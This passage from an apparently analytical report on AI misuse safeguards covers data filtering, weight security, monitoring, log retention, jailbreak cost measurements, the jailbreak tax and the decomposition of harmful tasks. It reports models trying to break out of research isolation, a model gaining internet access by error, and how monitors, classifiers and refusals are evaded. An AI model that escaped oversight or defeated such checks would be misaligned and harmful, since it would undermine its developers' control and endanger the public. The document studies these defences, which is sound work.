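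Instead of retraining the model, an attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put each paper's abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could read answers they had never learnt. Models with circuit breaking, a suppression method that scrambles the processing of harmful text, did badly even with the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protects against more kinds of attack, but none of the models withstood retraining together with supplied documents.

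The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the information, the attacker could have searched for it without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring when the model can read fifty papers, notice where they disagree and work out why an experiment failed. A model that reasons better depends less on what it has memorised. The study's lead author, Kyle O'Brien, shares this worry. Writing in a personal capacity in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he fears that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and predicts that it "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

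The same weakness can be useful on a closed system. A developer could give a model that lacks knowledge of pathogens a restricted library on the subject, and open that library only to verified researchers. This needs no special training method, and the developer can withdraw access at any time.

Hacking is harder to remove because little text is specific to it. A model finds flaws in a program by reading the code carefully, and it needs the same skill to fix them. In an experiment by Roland and colleagues, the cybersecurity module learnt from research papers, while the core of the model learnt from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module leaves a model that knows less of the security literature but can still program. The researchers measured how well the model predicts such papers, but did not test whether it can break into computer systems.

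Removal suits biology and chemistry much better than hacking, because an attacker in those fields needs many specific facts. Filtering might remove published attack code and guides to specific tools, but a strong programmer with access to documentation could make up for much of that loss. Developers will have to keep relying on classifiers and access rules for cyber abilities.

### What honest users lose

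Rathi and Radford found that removing medicine from a model slightly weakened its performance in biology, the most closely related subject, and did not affect other subjects. Filtering barely changed how Maiwald and colleagues' protein models performed on non-viral proteins. But people who design vaccines work on viral proteins, so they lose the same abilities that the filtering is meant to deny attackers.

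The loss was also uneven across virus families. The largest filtered model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the decline. Several other families showed hardly any. A model may still know about a subject left out of its training data if it can work much of it out from related material.

Hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary and concepts, so removing one can damage the other. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the hazardous knowledge and putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence in the training text, so that the model learns the material but learns to treat it differently. This could make refusals more precise on a closed system. With open weights, it gives up the main advantage of filtering, because the knowledge is still in the model and can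 be recovered.

### From small models to large ones

All the evidence on removing knowledge comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, but some of the trends are encouraging. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, up to 5 billion parameters. One likely reason is that small models mostly learn general patterns, which filtering doesn't remove, while larger ones also learn the specialised material that it does.

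How model size affects resistance to retraining is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining, as a share of their original training, to regain a removed ability, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, filtering out whole documents became no harder to undo as models grew from 113 million to 1 billion parameters. Filtering out tokens became somewhat harder to undo (from 0.16 to 0.23 million tokens of retraining), and their combined method became much harder to undo (from 0.39 to 2.09 million).

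A bigger gap also doesn't mean less danger. Take an imaginary training run of 10²⁷ operations and suppose filtering makes it 7,000 times less effective on the dangerous subject. The model then knows as much about that subject as an unfiltered model trained with

10²⁷ / 7,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. It answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so the imaginary filtered model would have about six times the effective training of a model that already knew a fair amount. The slowdown would probably be larger at that scale, if the trend continues, but nobody has checked. Confinement depends on how much ability remains, which a comparison with the unfiltered model doesn't measure.

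### Released models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta say they filter their training data, but in the public statements listed by O'Brien and colleagues, none of the companies says precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filtering had worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filtering was thorough or token. Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data of Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that of ESM3-open leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

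The more elaborate methods are still at the research stage. Roland and colleagues say that building removable modules into a commercial model would take significant effort, and that they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it simulated an attacker by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

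This test comes closer to measuring capability gain than any count of tokens, because it compares the most dangerous version of the model with what attackers could already get. It also covers supplied documents and retraining together, the combination that defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. But the result depends on how good OpenAI's attack was in the summer of 2025, and attackers can keep the weights and try again with better data and methods.

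## Keeping use on channels the developer can watch

Someone who downloads gpt-oss can use it without going through OpenAI's classifiers, identity checks or account rules. The same would be true of GPT-6 Astra if someone copied its weights. Developers apply these measures in the apps and APIs through which they sell access, so the measures limit only people who have no other way to use the model.

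Containment means keeping a system's weights, tools and network connections within limits the developer enforces. It closes few routes to harmful use by itself, but without it, attackers can bypass the safeguards at the interface.

### Protecting the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop:

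1. Amateurs
2. Skilled individuals looking for an easy target
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies
5. The same agencies' top-priority operations

The stricter standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 corresponds roughly to level 3. It requires a second person to authorise access to the weights, and limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The speed limit works because the files are so large. In an invented example, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the company much more time to notice.

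While developing Astra, OpenAI introduced new security measures, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and paused any Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the servers normally have to decrypt them to run the model.

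A standard aimed at non-state attackers does not protect against theft by a capable state, which is also the thief best able to run a stolen model. Access inside the company also matters, because researchers who test a model's abilities often work with a version that has no refusal training. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could misuse such a version or hand the weights to a foreign government, and that outsiders who break in might reach the same models. Security therefore has to be in place before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that society already requires this of people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology.

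Stolen weights lose value as other models catch up. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If so, a thief gets a model's capabilities about four months before someone who waits for an equivalent download. But trusted access is supposed to give defenders a head start during those months, so theft would undo much of its benefit.

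### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can learn the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Classifiers that look for harmful content don't prevent someone from copying a model by training another on its answers, because every answer the copier collects may be harmless. OpenAI's models help people write and defend software, and a model trained on enough of that help may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. A model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, is especially valuable to a copier because it often includes information that the answer leaves out. OpenAI shows users only a summary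 of this reasoning. In the company's automated tests, attempts to recover the full reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones.

This is a big improvement, but it covers only the hidden reasoning. Users still see the model's answers, summaries and tool use, and they can train another model on all of these. A developer can't hide answers from paying customers, so it has to look for those who are collecting them on a large scale.

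Usage limits make monitoring easier. Suppose someone trying to copy the model wants 10 million answers within 100 days, and each account may request 1,000 a day. They would need 100 accounts, each used to its limit every day. That is an obstacle if accounts are hard to get or the developer can tell that they are linked. Limits do much less against an attacker who needs only one exploit, because a limit low enough to prevent a long session of exploit writing would also interrupt ordinary programming.

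### What an agent can reach

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or opening web pages. The fewer tools and connections it has, the more of an attack a person must carry out by hand. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes such limits for Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox restricts what a program can access while it runs. By default, commands that Codex runs can change most files in the user's project and read many others on the computer, but can't use the network.

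These defaults are a compromise. Many programming tools need files from outside the project, so Codex may be able to read files that contain passwords or keys. Blocking network access prevents it from uploading those files directly, but also from downloading software the project needs. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within the sandbox, since an agent could alter software that the user later runs without restrictions.

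The Codex sandbox mainly protects the user from the agent's mistakes or from an outsider who has planted instructions in something the agent reads. It doesn't restrict a malicious user, who owns the computer and chooses the permissions. A sandbox limits misuse by the user only if the developer sets the bounds, which it can do when the agent runs on its servers. The user can still copy the agent's code and run it elsewhere, but then has to do much of the work that made the agent useful.

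### From research to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company's protections change as a model moves from research to release. The table adds details of internal use from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
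| Internal use | More of the internet, staff messages, code and company infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever users connect it to, within the product's limits | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as intended. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment enough to rely on it during research, so the company restricts what each program can do, runs the work on virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of this isolation. As a model becomes more widely used, it has to be less isolated, because an assistant that can't reach anything is not much use to employees or customers.

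OpenAI cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as its reason for no longer relying on isolation alone. A single gap can make isolation fail, and isolation doesn't show what the model does after getting out. In September, according to IT之家, a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

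Noticing the problem takes longer. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which lightweight detectors check every token and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, compared with the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates for its classifiers. The difference is partly because OpenAI's monitors examine long sequences of actions as well as individual exchanges.

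After release, alignment gives only partial protection against misuse, because the model has to judge users largely by what they tell it. Isolation gives even less, since users connect the model to their own systems. The developer therefore depends heavily on noticing misuse and cutting off the people responsible.

### Closing accounts

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access to its systems. Closing an account can't take back anything the attacker has already obtained, but it can slow further misuse. How much it does so depends on how long the account lasts and how hard it is to replace.

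Suppose the invented attacker gets accounts with the full abilities of the unguarded system. Each lasts *L* hours before the developer closes it, and a replacement takes *R* hours to get. If unfinished work carries over, the average time per intrusion is

200 × (1 + *R*/*L*) hours

The weaker public model takes 400 hours, so the accounts offer no lasting advantage once replacing an account (*R*) takes at least as long as the developer allows it to be used (*L*). If a replacement takes 10 hours, the developer has to close each account within 10 hours of use. If identity checks raise the replacement time to 300 hours, the developer has 300 hours. Identity checks therefore give the developer more time to notice misuse, even if attackers sometimes pass them.

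### Keeping records long enough

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider analyses each request and then discards it, so it can't compare today's requests with last week's. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) ended this arrangement for the company's most capable models. From 9 June 2026, organisations using them had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days. It already kept records of consumer use. The company argued that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when its safeguards can examine many requests together. It also sees attackers using credentials stolen from businesses, which is hard to detect without watching for unusual activity over time.

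By default, no Anthropic employee can read the records. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated check flags something, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes everything after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service enforces the record-keeping rule by blocking any request for a model that requires records if the account is set to zero retention.

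Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't argue for a 30-day retention period in particular. In the invented example, an intrusion takes 200 hours even with an unguarded system, which is five weeks of full-time work. The earliest records would be deleted before the intrusion was complete, unless something had already been flagged. Longer retention would help investigators, but it would also leave more confidential material for someone to steal.

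The data retention rule doesn't cover all dangerous abilities either. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic did not extend the rule to its latest Opus model, although Opus 5 could already write working exploits.

### Records that the developer can't read

Many businesses understood why Anthropic wanted to keep records but couldn't agree to it. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If Anthropic stored such data, these businesses would have to notify their own customers and change contracts.

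Anthropic had acknowledged that the policy posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it announced zero retention for eligible customers. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a new system as a compromise, and the company gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. An early version came out in late November. If Anthropic is right that effective detection requires stored records, those customers' use went without effective detection for nearly three months.

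Under the new system, customers still keep records for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. The cloud provider periodically runs Anthropic's software to scan the records. If the software finds signs of serious misuse, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the data behind it.

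This should still work well against stolen credentials, because the customer is a victim and wants the misuse to stop. Its security staff can also tell more easily than Anthropic whether an employee was working that night. But a company with a small security team may not read the alerts promptly.

The system is much weaker when the customer is the attacker, because without the data Anthropic can't tell real alerts from false ones. It would be unlikely to cut off a major bank because of one unexplained alert, and a criminal asked for an explanation will give a plausible lie. Misuse spread over several organisations is also harder to detect if the software scans each customer's records separately. Finding patterns across accounts was one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping records.

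Anthropic could reduce these problems by offering customer-held storage only to organisations it knows well, and by suspending customers who don't respond to a serious alert within a fixed time. In disputed cases, an outside reviewer cleared to see confidential material could read the flagged records. Customers would lose a little of the privacy they asked for, but someone other than the suspect could check the records.

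OpenAI is testing "private inference", which, according to Metz, would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. Automated checks might still run inside the protected system, but OpenAI would have to decide, without reading the customer's requests, whether to close an account.

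## What it costs to defeat safeguards, and how much ability survives

An attacker who can neither steal a model nor download it has to use the developer's service, where the usual way past the safeguards is a jailbreak. A jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on how much effort it takes to find and how much it reduces the quality of the model's work. Researchers have measured both, and for some models both are very low.

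### What a jailbreak costs to find

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split known jailbreaks into 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them automatically. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that one experienced tester chose by hand. The requests covered hacking and four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive), with 72 requests in each field. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

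| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first two prices are averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A skilled attacker would probably pay less, since 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But an attacker wants one jailbreak, not 63, and has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate that a careful attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak would spend $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. If the attacker spends less carefully, the estimates rise to as much as $954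 and $6,200, but the ranking stays the same. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

Those ranges leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI overstates its results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* when it says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. The full results count a jailbreak even if it works in only one field, and neither search found one for Grok 4.5 in biology. The expert's choices had produced ten biology jailbreaks for an earlier version, Grok 4.3, so Grok's defences in biology improved. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

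Some attackers wouldn't need a jailbreak. When the researchers openly put 180 technical requests to Grok 4.5, up to ten times each, it gave usable answers to 15 of them. The other three models together answered two. Anthropic's service blocked every openly harmful request before Fable 5 could answer, partly because of the very wide safety margin that biologists and security staff complained about. The leaderboard scores models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Publishing each model's false-alarm rate next to the price of defeating its safeguards would be fairer.

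### Getting a lower bound from zero successes

FAR.AI found no jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had nothing to divide its spending by. It could still estimate how rare a working combination must be. If a fraction *p* of all the possible combinations work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − *p*)^1000

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. If the true fraction were higher, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be below 5%, so the researchers can rule out higher fractions with 95% confidence. At 3 in 1,000, an attacker would have to try about 333 combinations on average to find one that worked. The $14,200 bound is the estimated cost of trying roughly that many.

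The bound therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 combinations and found nothing, the bound would have been about twice as high. It also describes an average, so some attackers will need fewer tries. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 tries.

More importantly, the calculation covers only random choices from FAR.AI's own collection. FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. These attacks are often more complicated and expensive, but the 3-in-1,000 figure doesn't apply to them because they aren't chosen at random. Any model that fails the test is easy to jailbreak, but FAR.AI calls the test a minimum standard because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to anyone who tries harder.

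There is already evidence of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that passed. They don't give its cost. By its own account, OpenAI had already used over 700,000 hours of chip time (measured in A100 equivalents, after a common AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, or more than 70 times FAR.AI's lower bound.

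### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with the developers' cooperation and measures the effort needed to defeat their safeguards in hours of expert time. Its testers pose as attackers and develop new jailbreaks when the known ones fail. By December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested.

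The effort needed to defeat safeguards rose sharply for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

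Progress on safeguards was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours to find, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences.

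The Decoder reported in 2026 that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried from OpenAI's list, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. GPT-5.5 later passed FAR.AI's test, either because the update helped or because the test was too easy to reveal the weakness.

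Developers have defended biology more heavily than hacking, so the figures of six hours for hacking and seven for biology don't show a trend. Both are very short compared with the invented example, in which the attacker with 1,000 hours would have to spend 450 of them searching before the weaker public model became the better choice. After a seven-hour search, the same attacker completes 4.5 intrusions, nearly as many as the 5 that an unguarded system allows. That assumes an expert does the searching and the developer doesn't notice, but a much less skilled attacker could take many times longer and still finish searching within 450 hours.

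Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of the effort needed to defeat safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, each new jailbreak mostly takes computing power.

Developers' own tests usually measure how often a model refuses, not what an attacker would have to spend to defeat its safeguards. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers to back up the model's own refusals, so these percentages don't show how much an attacker would have to spend.

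Bounty programmes pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, so they could in principle reveal a market price for them, but confidentiality agreements keep most of the results private. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers 28 jailbreaks, 15 of them from the company's bounty programme. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, which suggests that the programme helps with known attacks.

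### The jailbreak tax

FAR.AI's judges checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. A model may comply with a jailbroken request and still get the chemistry wrong. The loss in quality that a jailbreak causes is called the jailbreak tax:

tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025, when it seemed like good news for developers. They tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions, and some attacks removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. Others barely reduced it, so even then the tax protected only against attackers who picked a method that greatly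 reduced accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer Claude models in May 2026, using five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of posing the questions and kept the best score, as an attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, and Opus 4.6 at full effort lost 7.7%.

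| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at full effort, normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA work) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

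Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from the last test. Without it, the average tax falls from 7.7% to about 3.5%. The formula also understates the damage to weak models because it counts correct guesses as ability. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP, and Haiku 4.5 lost 47% of its advantage over that baseline, while Opus 4.6 lost only 3%.

The difference probably arises because many jailbreaks disguise the request, so the model has to work out what the user is asking before it can answer. Haiku 4.5 often failed at this step. Stronger models usually manage it, but the extra work still seems to interfere with long reasoning. Across all the models, the jailbreak tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP, which mostly tests recall. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because it rests on only five tests.

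An average over 28 jailbreaks is also the wrong figure for an attacker who can choose among them. With the strongest, an automated attack of the kind AISI had announced in February, Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy at full effort. On the three models that Anthropic guards with classifiers, this attack got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the latest version of those classifiers. Attacks refined until the classifier barely detected them degraded the answers no more than cruder attacks did. A developer therefore can't assume that a stricter classifier will force attackers to accept worse answers.

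The other jailbreaks did make the model less accurate. The next best got up to 84% of requests through but reduced accuracy by 10–14%, and some complicated ones got 52–92% through but reduced it by about a third. If Anthropic could reliably stop the strongest attack, the loss of accuracy from the remaining ones would matter again.

### Longer tasks

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of carrying out projects, which is much harder than answering questions. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model had to act as an agent, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks the average loss was 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the multiple-choice tests.

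This is the best evidence that the tax still protects against something. One plausible explanation is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a project needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. The chance of completing the project then falls from 82% to 54%, so a tax of 2% per step becomes a loss of about a third overall. (An attacker who can check each step and repeat the failures would lose much less.)

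The 40% is also an average, and losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The strongest attack did much worse here than on the questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the attack not having been adapted to agents, and they expect that a real attacker would adapt it. But the test was also too easy on the attacker, because where a jailbreak depended on disguising the work, the agent kept up the disguise in only 27.5–76.5% of its steps, on average, and a real monitor could have noticed the rest. Keeping up the disguise throughout might reduce ability further, though a better-designed attack might reduce it less.

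The multiple-choice questions are also a weak stand-in for harm. The researchers assume that a jailbreak damages answers to dangerous questions as much as it damages answers to these harmless ones. The questions also list the correct answer among the options, whereas someone trying to make a weapon needs the model to produce it. Even with a correct answer, that person would still have to do the laboratory work, where the novices in the 2025 trial mostly failed. These problems make the scores a poor measure of danger, but they matter less when comparing the same model with and without a jailbreak.

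AISI found a similar result with requests that developers actually prohibit. The answers it extracted with universal jailbreaks were close in accuracy to those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A better test would ask jailbroken models to write full laboratory procedures. AISI already scores the feasibility of such procedures from ordinary models on a ten-point scale, and has checked some in a real laboratory.

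### How large the tax would have to be

A successful jailbreak leaves a less effective route only if the tax is larger than the gap between the guarded model and the attacker's best alternative. Let *S* be what the attacker achieves with the unguarded strong model and *W* what they achieve with the best outside option. If the jailbreak costs almost nothing to find, it is worthless only when

tax ≥ 1 − *W*/*S*

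The invented attacker completes 5 intrusions with the strong model and 2.5 with the weaker public one, so the tax would have to be at least 50% to remove the strong model's advantage. If the measured losses applied directly to intrusions, which is a big assumption, a tax of 40% would leave 3 intrusions, 7.7% would leave 4.6, and 2% would leave 4.9, all more than the attacker would complete by switching models. The required tax also rises as the gap between the two models grows, while the measured tax has been falling as models improve.

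The results for Opus 4.6 suggest the same conclusion without the invented numbers. Under an average jailbreak, it did roughly as well as Opus 4.5 did normally, although Opus 4.6 reasoned for longer. Anthropic released the two models less than three months apart. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. If the gap is similar in biology, a jailbroken leading model would still be ahead of anything an attacker could download.

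Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe, unless they have measured it for that model, jailbreak and task. The advice is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest, though the study covers only Anthropic's models. Timm and colleagues go further and cite the study as showing that the tax disappears as models improve, but the results for agents don't yet support that.

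### Who may test, and who may publish

Outsiders can test a model thoroughly only if its developer cooperates or at least tolerates the testing. AISI has agreements with several companies. According to OpenAI, AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, as ongoing work not tied to a single launch. FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, also tests models for developers before release. Independent researchers are in a weaker position because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and the legal protections companies offer people who report security flaws often exclude jailbreaks.

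Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a specific way to report jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no confidentiality agreement, and they may inform other companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing.

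Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies may prefer not to acknowledge such reports because a record of known dangers could help someone sue them.

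A published jailbreak saves other attackers the work of finding it, so researchers should give the developer time to respond before publishing. That doesn't justify silence after the repair. Google objects that programmes for reporting jailbreaks are the wrong solution, because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's response to Amazon's report supports them, since the company had a new classifier for the reported technique within weeks. Even if some repairs take years, a developer has to know about a problem before it can start fixing it.

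FAR.AI's practice is a reasonable compromise. It published costs and success rates but removed details that would help an attacker. It gave the companies a full version beforehand, which governments, developers and established researchers can also request. Journalists have made similar choices. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, describes how AISI's testers got one system to give a home recipe for a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed to withhold the system's name. FAR.AI did name the weak models, which helps attackers choose one. But attackers could find out anyway for a few hundred dollars, and customers and regulators had no comparable figures.

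Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse like the one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once and let the researcher publish after a limited delay. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak, which outsiders currently can't see. Fix times matter a great deal if jailbreaks are easy to find. If the hypothetical attacker can replace a lost jailbreak with seven hours of work, the developer must fix each one within about nine hours of use to make the weaker public model the attacker's better choice.

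## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

Someone who splits a harmful project into parts may never need a jailbreak, which gets a model to answer a request it should have refused. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and had a chatbot draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Many honest applicants ask for the same help, and the chatbot had no way of checking the false name that made these applications fraudulent.

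A classifier that checks one request at a time can classify all of these correctly and still miss the fraud. After a jailbreak, the developer can train the classifier on the request it misclassified, but here there is no such request to train on. Blocking requests for cover letters would mostly hurt people looking for work.

Splitting a task doesn't always help the attacker much. The man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he could probably have found the same information with a search engine.

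An attacker can spread the parts of a harmful task over many conversations or accounts, so that no single record shows the whole project. The attacker can also divide the parts between two models, giving a strong one the hard but harmless work and a weaker one the rest.

### Two models, neither of them jailbroken

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, introduced the approach of dividing a harmful task between a strong and a weak model. In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus refused to write one, and Llama 2 70B seldom could. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama then added the hole, the pair succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, compared with about 3% at most for either model alone. Opus wrote only secure code, so a developer testing it alone would have found no fault.

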